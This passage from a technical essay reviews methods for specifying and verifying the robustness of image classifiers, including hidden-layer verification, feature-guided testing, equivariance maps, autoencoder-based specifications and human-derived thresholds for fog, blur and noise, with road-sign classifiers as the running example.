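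The Z3 solver does the checking by deciding whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. Exact refinement made the steps so small that the search took too long, so Huang and colleagues used an approximate version. In this version, a step from the earlier layer only has to land in the box between two neighbouring rungs, with the rungs at most $\varepsilon$ apart. For the image networks they set $\varepsilon$ to 1.0, the same as the step size. The third theorem assumes exact refinement, so it doesn't strictly apply to those runs.

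The manipulations in the program are simple. For each selected unit $p$, it chooses a direction $d(p)$ of $-1$, 0 or $+1$ and computes

$$\delta_k(\alpha)(p) = \alpha(p) + d(p)\,s_p,$$

where $s_p$ is a fixed span. The region extends a set number of spans to either side. In the image experiments the span was 1 and the number of spans was also 1, so each selected unit could go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay where it was.

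The program selects the units whose activations lie farthest from the layer's average, on the theory that these hold the most explicit information about the picture. Trying all combinations of 150 units would still be infeasible, so the program splits them into groups of five and treats the groups as independent. This turns one problem of size $2^{150}$ into 30 problems of size $2^5$, but the search can miss a class change that depends on a particular combination of shifts in different groups.

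When a shift changes the label, an engineer will want to see the picture that corresponds to it. To produce this picture, the program works backwards through the layers, finding earlier activations that would produce the later ones. Several pictures may produce the same activations, but the program can use any of them because the rest of the network can't distinguish them. Pooling layers keep only the highest value in each small block, so for these layers the program reuses the other values from the original photograph and replaces only the highest.

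Sometimes the solver finds no image that would produce a given activation vector, and the program discards that vector. This probably happens often. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels (28 by 28), while the first layer of the network that Huang and colleagues tested on it has 21,632 units. Because the 784 pixel values determine all 21,632 activations, the vectors that images can produce occupy only a small part of the activation space, and changing a few units independently will generally give a vector outside it. If the program kept such vectors, it could report failures that no image can cause.

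### A class change the input layer misses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that takes the two coordinates of a point and predicts whether the point lies above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 units each and was right more than 99% of the time after training on 5,000 points.

Each coordinate of the starting point (3.59, 1.11) can change by up to 1, so the region is a square from 2.59 to 4.59 in the first coordinate and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the second. With steps of 1, the manipulations reach the square's four corners and the midpoints of its four sides. All eight points get the same label as the centre, so the network counts as safe with respect to these manipulations. But the label changes elsewhere in the square, so the steps were not minimal.

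In the first hidden layer, the program picks units 17 and 19 and lets their activations move by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. One of the shifted activation vectors maps back to a point in the plane with the other label. The search in the input layer missed this class change.

This is good evidence that coarse steps miss label changes, but weaker evidence for working in hidden layers, because a finer grid over the square would probably have found the change too. Steps of 0.1 give 441 points, which a computer can label almost instantly. The label change may not be an error. A network this accurate must put its boundary close to the true curve, so the point probably does lie on the other side of that curve. In that case the square broke the rule that all points in a region should belong to one class.

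### What the search found in 2017

Huang and colleagues ran their program, DLV, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They tested it on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, which are collections of small images, and on VGG16, a much larger network for ImageNet.

| Network | Where the changes happen | What the search found | Time to find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 600,810 weights | First hidden layer, up to 150 of 21,632 units | Most digits changed label within 100 unit changes, some within 30 | Up to several minutes |
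| CIFAR-10, 1,250,858 weights | First hidden layer, up to 500 units | Wrong labels, such as a truck | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| VGG16, 138,357,544 weights | Second hidden layer, up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 units | One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 unit changes; another kept its label | Not given |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | First hidden layer, up to 1,000 units | "Stop" became a speed limit, and "go right" became "go straight" | Seconds to about 20 minutes |

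This was a large advance for a program that had to call a logic solver. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier method that encoded a whole network as constraints and handled six neurons, and a rival from the same period that handled 300 units. But most of the table is about finding errors. For MNIST, the program reached the output layer and reported that digits were safe when it could change at most 40 units, or about 0.2% of the first hidden layer. The computation needed for a full check grows exponentially with the number of features, and Huang and colleagues call it prohibitive for larger images.

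They also compared DLV with two methods that change pixels directly, using 500 MNIST digits. DLV changed the label of 52% of the digits when it could alter 75 units, 79% with 150 units and 98% with 450. With 450 units, the changed digits were an average $L_2$ distance of 0.27 from the originals. JSMA, which uses the network's derivatives to choose pixels, changed the label of 99% at an average distance of 0.11. Going through the hidden layer had no advantage here for finding the smallest harmful change.

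### Who can judge an activation

One reason Huang and colleagues give for working in hidden layers is that deeper layers seem to respond less and less to irrelevant variation, until a simple linear classifier can separate the classes. Hidden activations may also reveal visual features, such as the red frame of a street sign, without anyone having to define them. Nobody can establish that the steps in one layer are minimal, so refining them in the next layer provides another chance to catch an error.

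None of this gives an engineer a way to choose the boundary of $\eta_k$. The framework assumes that a human observer can judge which activation vectors should share a class with $x$, but people can't recognize a stop sign in a list of 21,632 numbers. Inspecting the images that the program maps back is a real test, but it happens after the search, and the specification must state beforehand how far an activation may move. Vectors that correspond to no image can't be checked this way at all.

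The image experiments started in the first or second hidden layer. Their listed settings limit how much each unit's activation may change but not how much the image may change, so whoever inspects the results must judge whether the altered sign still looks like a stop sign.

The paper introduces manipulations as models of scratches, bad camera angles and weather, but the ones in its program add 1 to some units and subtract 1 from others. These shifts aren't linked to any number in the traffic-sign table, so a carmaker who knows that a network is safe for shifts of 1 in 40 units can't infer anything about 10 degrees of yaw or 100 metres of visibility. The general definition allows a better operator. If someone could work out how a yaw of $\theta$ degrees changes the activations in layer $k$, that change would be a manipulation in the full sense, with a parameter that the engineer can measure.

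### Steps guided by visible features

One way to avoid this problem is to change the pixels directly and use features found without the network. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used SIFT, an older algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image without a neural network. SIFT returns a position, a size and a strength for each spot. Their method turns the spots into a probability map that is highest around the strong ones, and concentrates its changes there. It needs only the network's outputs, and every result is already an image, so nothing has to be mapped back to pixels.

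Wicker and colleagues set up the search as a two-player game. One player picks a spot in the picture, and the other picks nearby pixels and decides whether to raise or lower their values. The game ends when the label changes or the picture is too far from the original. The program plays many games partly at random and returns to the promising opening moves.

They tested the winning entry of a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. Changing an average of 4.85 of a picture's 37,632 values altered the label, and each picture took 0.3 seconds. They then got the network to label as green all of the roughly 500 pictures it had previously labelled otherwise, changing 3.23 values on average. In another test, they printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The object detector still labelled the light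 as an oven, a microwave or a television screen, so at least some of these changes remain effective from different viewpoints.

Given unlimited time, the search finds the smallest harmful change among pictures on a grid with step $\tau$. Wicker and colleagues also state when a search that finds nothing would count as a proof. Suppose that the network's confidence changes by at most $\hbar$ per unit of distance, and that a class change always involves a confidence gap of at least $\ell$. They then require

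$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar},$$

so that a picture between grid points is too close to one of them to have a different label. The trouble is that confidence varies smoothly. Two pictures just either side of a class boundary have almost the same confidence, so the true $\ell$ is close to zero and the grid becomes impossibly fine. Estimating $\ell$ from training and test pictures, one of the options they suggest, gives a more convenient number but no proof. The condition also adds up the differences over all pixel values, and a picture can be half a step off the grid in every value at once.

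SIFT makes it easier to say which part of the image the search alters, but it doesn't make the alteration realistic. In the experiments, each step set one pixel to its lowest or highest value, which resembles a faulty sensor more than rain or a tilted camera.

### Maps that follow a rotation through the network

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked what a real image transformation does to the activations. Let $\varphi$ be the first few layers of a network and $g$ a transformation of the picture, such as a rotation by 90 degrees. They looked for a map $M_g$ that satisfies

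$$\varphi(gx) \approx M_g\,\varphi(x)$$

for every picture $x$. If $\varphi$ is invertible, some map of this kind always exists: recover the picture, transform it, and run the layers again. Lenc and Vedaldi wanted one that was simple, meaning linear apart from a constant shift, and that worked for all pictures.

Even for a small array of hand-designed image features, such a map has about a million coefficients, and fitting them all to 1,000 pictures gave poor results. The fit improved greatly when each new value could depend on only five old ones, which left 0.2% of the coefficients nonzero. In a convolutional network, where units are arranged like the pixels of a picture, the map first moves the values at each position to their new position and then mixes them. A homography moves pixels in a similar way, but the map also needs the mixing step because rotating the picture by 90 degrees turns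 vertical edges into horizontal ones, which a different filter detects.

To test the maps, they transformed ImageNet pictures, ran them through the first layers of AlexNet, applied a map to undo the effect, and used the remaining layers to classify the result. AlexNet's normal error rate was 43%, and flipping the pictures upside down or rotating them by 90 degrees raised it to 75%. With a map after the first convolutional layer, the rate fell back to 43% for the flipped pictures and 44% for the rotated ones. With a map after the fifth layer, it fell only to 51% and 53%. A linear map can therefore undo these transformations almost perfectly early in the network, but less well later.

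Lenc and Vedaldi also counted how many of a layer's channels (the outputs of one filter across the picture) hardly change under a transformation. Between the first and fifth convolutional layers, the share rose from 54% to nearly 100% for mirror images but fell from 55% to 18% for upside-down pictures. The claim that deeper layers ignore more irrelevant variation therefore held for a change the network had learned to ignore, but failed for one absent from its training data. An engineer's list of changes to ignore is likely to include some that were also absent from training.

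A family of such maps, one for each yaw angle, would provide the physically meaningful manipulation that DLV lacks. It would also save time, because the early layers would need to process the photograph only once. When Lenc and Vedaldi used the maps to estimate how far cats' heads were tilted, scoring the possible poses with AlexNet's features took between a ninth and a twelfth of the time, usually with slightly larger errors. But the maps are approximate, and a proof would have to account for their error. Even small errors in the activations can matter. From the third convolutional layer on, the maps that reproduced the activations most closely gave worse classifications than maps fitted to get the labels right. The simulated fog had the same problem, since the network reacted badly even though the pixels matched well.

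*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) applies the idea to camera movements. For each movement, it fits a map back to the original features and divides the remaining error by the distance the movement had shifted the features, so a perfect map scores 0. The tests include combined movements, such as up and to the right, that were not in the training pairs. Even features trained to be invariant to movement scored 0.38 and 0.45, so they were not fully invariant, and a fitted map could still account for more than half of the change.

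Fitting a map for every movement and layer is laborious, and one may pick the wrong form of map. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (October 2026), Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters proposed tests that don't require fitting a map. If an invertible map relates the activations for the original picture to those for the rotated one, then each must determine the other exactly, whatever the map is. They checked this on all 65,536 black-and-white pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, using a filter that detects edges in one direction. Under a half turn the score was a perfect 1, even though the filter's output changes sign. A test that expected the output only to turn with the picture would have counted that sign change as a large error. Under a quarter turn the score was 0.195.

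For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use a substitute score that compares how similar the pictures are to one another before and after the transformation. It is exact only if the activations undergo a pure rotation or reflection. Either score can rule out a map but can't supply one, and a high score doesn't show that the network follows any particular rule. The substitute is also barely affected when interpolation destroys detail. Thick fog is a worse case because it erases detail permanently, so no invertible map links the clear sign to the foggy one and these tests don't apply.

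### Specifications in an encoder's space

A sign classifier's activations aren't designed for people to read, but another network can provide a smaller, tidier set of numbers. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a variational autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses a picture to a short code and another, the decoder, redraws the picture from that code. Their encoder reduced each picture from a simulated car on a track from 5,120 grey pixels to eight numbers.

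They verified networks that steer, but the procedure would suit a classifier. For a certain range of steering, such as left turns, they sample codes within two standard deviations of the average for that range, and wrap the samples in the smallest convex shape that contains them. They enlarge this shape slightly to allow for variation, though the codes of unusual pictures can still fall outside it. Then they join the decoder to the steering network $F$ and require

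$$F(D(z)) \in A \quad\text{for every } z \in C,$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $C$ the shape and $A$ the permitted steering range. For road signs, $C$ would enclose the codes of many stop-sign pictures and $A$ would be the single label "stop". Such a requirement covers a whole family of pictures instead of the surroundings of one photograph.

To cover changed conditions, Parameshwaran and Wang added brighter, darker or blurred copies of the pictures and trained a new autoencoder for each condition and strength. On clear pictures, both of their steering networks met all five requirements. With brightness anywhere between 50% and 150% of normal, the larger network, ResNet18, failed two of them. The smaller one failed a requirement even in the narrower range of 80% to 120%. Most successful checks took less than a second, and a check on the pixels took almost ten times as long. The pixel check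 covered a different set of pictures, so the times can't be used to judge which guarantee is stronger.

As with the learned weather generators, the result provides little information about a photograph that the decoder can't reproduce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that reproducing a picture hardly affects the steering, and aim for a difference of about 1%. They also assume that every code inside the convex shape belongs with the codes at its corners. They argue that any such code is a weighted average of codes with the right steering, but a decoder is not linear, so the average of two codes for left turns could decode to something else. For road signs, a code halfway between those for a stop sign in sunlight and one at night might decode to a dim stop sign or to a reddish smear.

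It is also somewhat unclear what the steering is compared with. The simulator's autopilot supplied the recorded steering, but one of the paper's formulas selects the pictures by the output of the network under test. If the program follows that formula, any pictures on which the network turns the wrong way will be filed under the wrong turn, and the check will measure whether the network's prediction is preserved rather than whether it is correct.

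The eight numbers are easier to handle than 21,632 activations but, like the activations, have no units. In a plot of the codes, clear and blurred pictures form separate clusters, so the autoencoder evidently encodes blur. But no single coordinate corresponds to the width of the blur, and the brightness range is set only by the choice of training pictures. To widen that range from 20% to 30%, an engineer has to make new pictures, train a new autoencoder and draw a new shape.

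## Using human observers to set how far a change may go

Fog or yaw can be applied to a picture at any strength, so someone has to decide how much of each change the classifier must withstand. Hu and colleagues base that limit on human judgment. They argue that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision about a picture, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either.

### A score for visible damage

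The same brightness shift affects different pictures differently, which complicates the simplest approach of finding the largest shift at which people still recognise the object. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value can wash out the lettering on a sunlit sign but may make the sign easier to read at dusk. Limits are even harder to set for manipulations with several parameters, because the effect of one parameter often depends on the values of the others.

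Hu and colleagues therefore measure the damage to each picture, using two existing measures of image quality. The first, VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), is infinite when a change is too faint to see. The second, VIF (visual information fidelity), estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. It is 1 for a perfect copy, falls towards 0 as the picture degrades, and exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture. Their visual-change score for an original $x$ and a changed version $x'$ is

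$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1,\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VIF works on local detail, meaning the differences between nearby pixels, at several scales. It treats the detail in the changed picture as the original detail multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise. For one patch at one scale,

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\log\!\big(1+g^2\sigma^2/(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2)\big)}{\log\!\big(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2\big)},$$

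where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original detail, $\sigma_v^2$ the variance of the added noise, and $\sigma_n^2$ a constant that represents noise in the eye. The full measure sums the top and the bottom over all patches and scales before dividing.

Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the differences between them, so the score stays at 0 until clipping destroys detail. The score can therefore differ between the sunlit sign and the dusk sign.

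Fog on a flat sign reduces contrast, so $g$ is the transmission $t$ from the fog formula. Suppose $\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2$ is 100. For the earlier sign at 30 metres in 100-metre visibility, $t$ was 0.41, so VIF is $\log 17.6/\log 101 = 0.62$ and the score is 0.38. At 60 metres the score is 0.71.

### The experiment

The procedure came from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise limit the brain's ability to reprocess the picture, an ability standard networks lack.

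To fit their budget, Hu and colleagues let participants choose between only two answers, car or not a car. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of the eight transformations chosen earlier, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of an original ImageNet picture and a changed version, with the strength of the changes spread over the whole range of the score. Five people judged each picture, which gave 40,000 answers on changed pictures and 40,000 on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and answers from anyone who failed the attention checks were discarded.

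This takes much less time than labelling a training set. The 5,000 judgements of changed pictures for one transformation take 1,000 seconds of viewing, whereas Hu and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 training pictures takes 600,000 seconds.

### From answers to a threshold

Hu and colleagues find where people begin to fail by sorting the pairs by score, dividing the scale into equal intervals, and smoothing the results. For each interval, they use a one-sided binomial test to calculate the probability of at least as many errors as observed if people were as accurate as they are on the original images.

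Suppose people classify 95% of the originals correctly and an interval contains 100 judgements, so that one would expect five errors. Ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the customary 5% and counts as a real drop. Nine or more would occur about 6% of the time, which doesn't. The threshold is the upper end of the first interval with a real drop, so the tolerated range includes an interval in which people have already become worse. (The printed rule looks for a probability of *at least* 0.05. For an ordinary binomial test that inequality is backwards, since they describe the threshold as the point of a significant drop.)

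The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment. With 1,000 judgements in the interval, about 63 errors would count as a drop, an error rate of 6.3% instead of 10%. A carmaker who recruits fewer people will therefore tend to get a wider range and hold its classifier to a stricter standard, even if human eyesight is no different. It would be better to fix in advance the size of drop that matters, say two percentage points.

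### Correctness and prediction preservation

Hu and colleagues turn the thresholds into two requirements. For correctness preservation, let $A_0$ be the network's accuracy on the originals and $A(t_c)$ its accuracy on changed pictures with scores up to the threshold $t_c$:

$$A(t_c)=P\big(N(x')=f(x')\,\big|\,\Delta_v(x,x')\le t_c\big)\ \ge\ A_0 .$$

For prediction preservation, let $S(t)$ be the share of labels that stay the same:

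$$S(t)=P\big(N(x')=N(x)\,\big|\,\Delta_v(x,x')\le t\big),\qquad S(t_p)\ge S(\varepsilon).$$

The baseline $S(\varepsilon)$ comes from the pairs with the mildest changes, those scoring below $\varepsilon$. In the human experiment, these are the mildest 5% of pairs. Because they serve as the comparison, the network doesn't have to keep 100% of its labels. Engineers can check this second requirement on unlabelled pictures from the road, since it needs no correct labels.

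Both requirements are about averages, so they are weaker than requiring $N(T(x,\theta))=N(x)$ for every $\theta$ in the range. A network can satisfy correctness preservation if the changes fix as many of its errors as they cause. It can also fail on changes near the limit and still pass, if most of the test changes are mild.

In the human version of $S$, the answers to the original picture and to its altered version come from different people, because nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Some of the "changed" answers are therefore ordinary disagreements between viewers.

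### The thresholds

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10. For brightness on ImageNet, their text gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.86, but their table gives 0.87 for both. The values below are from the table.

| Change | ImageNet, correctness $t_c$ | ImageNet, prediction $t_p$ | CIFAR-10, correctness $t_c$ | CIFAR-10, prediction $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
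| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |

The gap for contrast is wide. In the fog example, where visibility is 100 metres, a score of 0.28 corresponds to a sign 22 metres away that keeps 52% of its contrast. A score of 0.77 corresponds to a sign 66 metres away that keeps 14%. Setting the limit at 0.77 instead of 0.28 would triple the distance at which the classifier has to handle the same fog.

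A classifier's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change if it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces. That may have happened here, but chance probably contributed too, because the gap is reversed on CIFAR-10. A baseline that was unusually high by chance would make a small drop in agreement look significant. I would want a second experiment before putting 0.28 in a specification.

People also tolerated different amounts of change on the two datasets. JPEG compression has a threshold of 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurry even unaltered. For a sign classifier that works on small crops, the ImageNet thresholds would probably allow too much change. Hu and colleagues accept that thresholds don't carry over from one kind of picture to another, but argue that they do apply to new pictures of the same kind. Their evidence is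 that two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, gave curves similar to the full set's. This is an easy test to pass, because the full set contains both subsets and the subsets must share some pictures.

### Checking ResNet-50 and the other networks

To check ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 pictures and added noise up to the threshold of 0.91. Accuracy fell by 0.0045 on average, or 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. They accept the requirement with 95% confidence only if the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. Here

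$$0.0045 + 1.645\times 0.0061 = 0.0145 > 0,$$

so ResNet-50 fails. It also fails prediction preservation, where the same sum is $0.0011+1.645\times0.0045=0.0085$.

This rule is strict. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a network passes only if it is at least one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. ResNet-50 could not pass, because it classified 99.53% of the clean pictures correctly and so could gain at most 0.47 points. Its failure means that the test could not rule out a drop in accuracy. Larger batches would reduce the standard deviation and make the test more informative.

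None of the 13 networks satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. For the ImageNet networks, the estimated drops in accuracy were only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and several of these networks kept their labels slightly better than the baseline required. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the drops were 0.8 to 8 points, and the larger ones are hard to attribute to the rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on changes from the whole human range might close the gaps.

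They also argue that prediction preservation exposes networks that accuracy alone would miss. One of their examples is RLATAugMixNoJSD, a CIFAR-10 network that ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression (96.59%) but last for keeping its labels (93.65%). These numbers are inconsistent. The network was right on 99.42% of the original images, so in a two-class task nearly every changed label is a new mistake, and its accuracy should be about 94.2% or less. A network called RLAT has the opposite mismatch, with 94.43% accuracy and 97.73% of labels kept, so the two networks' entries for kept labels may be swapped. For networks this accurate, the two requirements nearly coincide in a two-class task, and the main advantage of prediction preservation is that it needs no ground-truth labels.

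### A brief look and an easy choice

Whether 200 milliseconds is long enough depends on the picture. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that, on an ordinary recognition task, people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds performed 92% as well as they did after 2 seconds. *What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, 2020) used pictures that had been cut down until any further loss would make them very hard to recognise. When a mask followed the picture, people recognised 18% of these pictures after 200 milliseconds and 45% after 500, and they kept improving beyond 2 seconds.

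Thresholds from a 200-millisecond experiment are probably lower than a driver's would be, because a driver usually has a few seconds to read a sign. Extra time helps most when pictures are barely recognisable, as they are at the end of a tolerated range. With no time limit, people in Ollikka's experiment on unusual poses recognised 98.9% of rotated objects and took only 2 seconds on average to answer.

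The choice of classes has the opposite effect. Deciding whether a picture contains a car takes little detail, and guessing is right half the time. This is presumably why the threshold for defocus blur is 0.98, at which people could still do the task with almost none of the visual information left. Nobody could tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80 in a picture that blurry. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with sign classes that people might confuse.

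### A different scale for changes of viewpoint

The score doesn't work for camera movement. If a picture is rotated by one degree, the detail at each position is no longer a scaled copy of the original detail there, so VIF counts the mismatch as noise. A sign that anyone could still read would then score as badly damaged. Shen, Hu and colleagues extended the method in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), but for this reason they restrict it to pixel-level changes and call for other measures for geometric ones.

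No ready replacement exists. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) tested six other measures, four of them based on neural networks. It compared each measure's limit with how far a picture can be rotated, shifted, enlarged or changed in colour before people notice a difference. None of the six matched people on all four changes. People also notice a change well before it stops them recognising an object, so even a measure that matched them would not show how much change a classifier should tolerate.

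Yaw has a physical unit, though, and 10 degrees is the same camera movement in every photograph. An engineer can skip the score, show people signs at various angles, and record where their accuracy drops. To compare the result with fog or blur, one could use the scale that Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, build directly from human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d - \bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

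Here $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation between people on the undistorted pictures. More negative values mean greater difficulty. The scale works for any kind of change, but it gives one number to a whole condition, such as "contrast at 5%", so a bright photograph and a dark one get the same value under the same setting. Xu and colleagues also had only four participants per condition.

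### How people and networks compare

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were more robust than three leading networks to nearly all of 12 kinds of image degradation. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, but their skill generalized poorly to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, though the two look very similar to people.

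Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,718 participants, 16 classes, 14 image changes and 21 networks. They plotted accuracy against the visual-change score and took the area under the curve. This gives every level of visual change equal weight, so results on mild changes don't hide failures near the limit. No network matched human accuracy over the full range. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people only at scores above 0.85. The gaps between networks and people were largest for blur.

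Their results also suggest that one human experiment could set the limit for a whole family of changes, which would save money. Human accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, and the effects of five kinds of blur were also similar to one another. The networks reacted differently to strong Gaussian noise than to strong uniform noise, so an engineer still has to test the network on each kind.

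Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, report that the best networks have caught up with people. They invented six distortions unlikely to occur in any training set, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. They then tested 58 networks and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best network roughly equalled the best person on three distortions and was far ahead on the other three, which covered parts of the object or altered brightness in a checkerboard pattern. This is consistent with the results of Shen and colleagues, who compared each network with the average person on a different set of changes. Blur and noise, where people still led over most of the range, are also closer than mosaics to what a car's camera encounters.

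Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and networks fail on the same pictures. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect by chance. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time should coincide on 82% of pictures by chance. If they coincide on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and networks. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors resemble one another's more than any network's errors resemble people's. A network can therefore match human accuracy on average and still misread signs that every driver can read, and a requirement based on averages will not catch this.

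### When people disagree

The human labelling function $f$ gives each image one class, but people don't always agree, even on clear pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures with trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the pictures needed more than one label. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to objects that stand out at first viewing. When GPT-4o gave a different answer from the annotators on difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

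Labels are less reliable on hard pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that networks tend to get wrong, have a wrong label. For pictures from outside ImageNet, the estimate relies on one annotator, who missed 29% of the wrong labels in a control test. Correcting for this raises the figure to 44%. Some apparent failures of robustness are therefore due to wrong labels. Both accuracies in the ResNet-50 check come from the same original pictures, so most label errors should cancel, but a difference of 0.45 points is small enough for the remaining errors to matter.

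Observers also disagree about weather, because its categories have no sharp boundaries. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), volunteers judged how much cloud hid a view. For pictures the reference annotator had labelled "cloudy", 59% of the volunteers' votes went to the next category, "obscured", and only 21% to "cloudy", despite written definitions. The reference annotator later relabelled 232 of the pictures and changed 54% of the exact labels, but where a picture got a visibility rating both times, the second was nearly always within one category of the first.

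*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists ambiguous guidelines among the causes of inconsistent labels. Better instructions help, but they can't remove disagreement where the categories themselves have no sharp boundary. For a sign classifier, an engineer could record the share of people who give each answer and end the tolerated range where agreement falls below, say, 95%. A majority vote would not distinguish a sign that everyone can read from one that only three in five people can read.

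### Where human sight is the wrong limit

Hu and colleagues use the human standard because these systems automate tasks people normally do. The standard is reasonable as a minimum, and it allows a network to do better. Li and colleagues show that there can be room to do so. When they trained a large network on their distortions, its accuracy on pictures covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the pictures contained usable information that the network had missed before training on them.

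For surface inspection, the range of changes that humans can handle may be far too small. A factory might install a classifier because inspectors miss hairline scratches. If an experiment with 200-millisecond glances set the limits, the classifier would not have to find those scratches either. The correct label has to come from a microscope or a measurement of the surface, and the classifier has to tolerate as much oil film or dim lighting as occurs on the production line.

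A car that reads road signs falls somewhere between these cases. A driver who can't read a sign in fog knows it and can slow down, but a classifier returns one of its labels anyway. So even if the classifier reads pictures as well as people do, the car may not be as safe as one with a careful driver. The carmaker can require the classifier to read pictures that people can't, because the changed pictures are made from clear photographs whose labels are known. But it then has to decide what the right answer is for a picture nobody can read.

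## Changes that alter the correct answer

A classifier should not keep its label when a change makes the image impossible for anyone to read, turns one class into another, or is itself what the system has to find. In all three cases $f(T(x,\theta))$ differs from $f(x)$, so a classifier that was right about the original and keeps its label is over-invariant.

### Three ways the answer can change

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) notes that a 1 rotated by 90 degrees is the Chinese character for one. Mirroring turns a right arrow into a left arrow. *CeyMo* (2021), a dataset of road-marking images, had few left arrows, so it added mirrored images of right arrows and labelled them as left arrows. It did not mirror images with bus-lane, cycle-lane or "slow" markings, which mean nothing when mirrored.

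Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, randomly flipped traffic-sign pictures to get more training data, and recognition fell by 6.78%. They attribute the drop to the asymmetry of the signs. Two of their 14 classes, "no left" and "no right", are mirror images of each other, so any flipped picture of either sign that kept its old label was mislabeled.

Dirt over the first digit of a speed limit sign removes the evidence that separates 30 from 80, which leaves the image with no correct label rather than a different one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, allows for this by giving the human labelling function an extra value, $\bot$, for images that people cannot label. The strength of the manipulation is a poor guide to when this happens, since a small smudge over the digit is worse than heavy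 dirt that leaves the sign clear. When Temel and colleagues added more dirt patterns to the camera's view, accuracy did not always fall, because the new patterns often missed the sign.

In surface inspection, the mask operator that draws a scratch on a car's camera lens also draws the defect that the classifier has to find, a scratch on the part. If the factory accepts scratches up to 2 millimetres long, the correct label is "good" up to that length and "defective" beyond it. The classifier may also have to ignore scratches on its own camera lens. If a lens scratch and a part scratch ever produce the same picture, no classifier that uses a single picture can label both correctly. The system then has to compare several pictures, in which only the lens scratch stays in the same place.

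### Ranges that differ by class and by image

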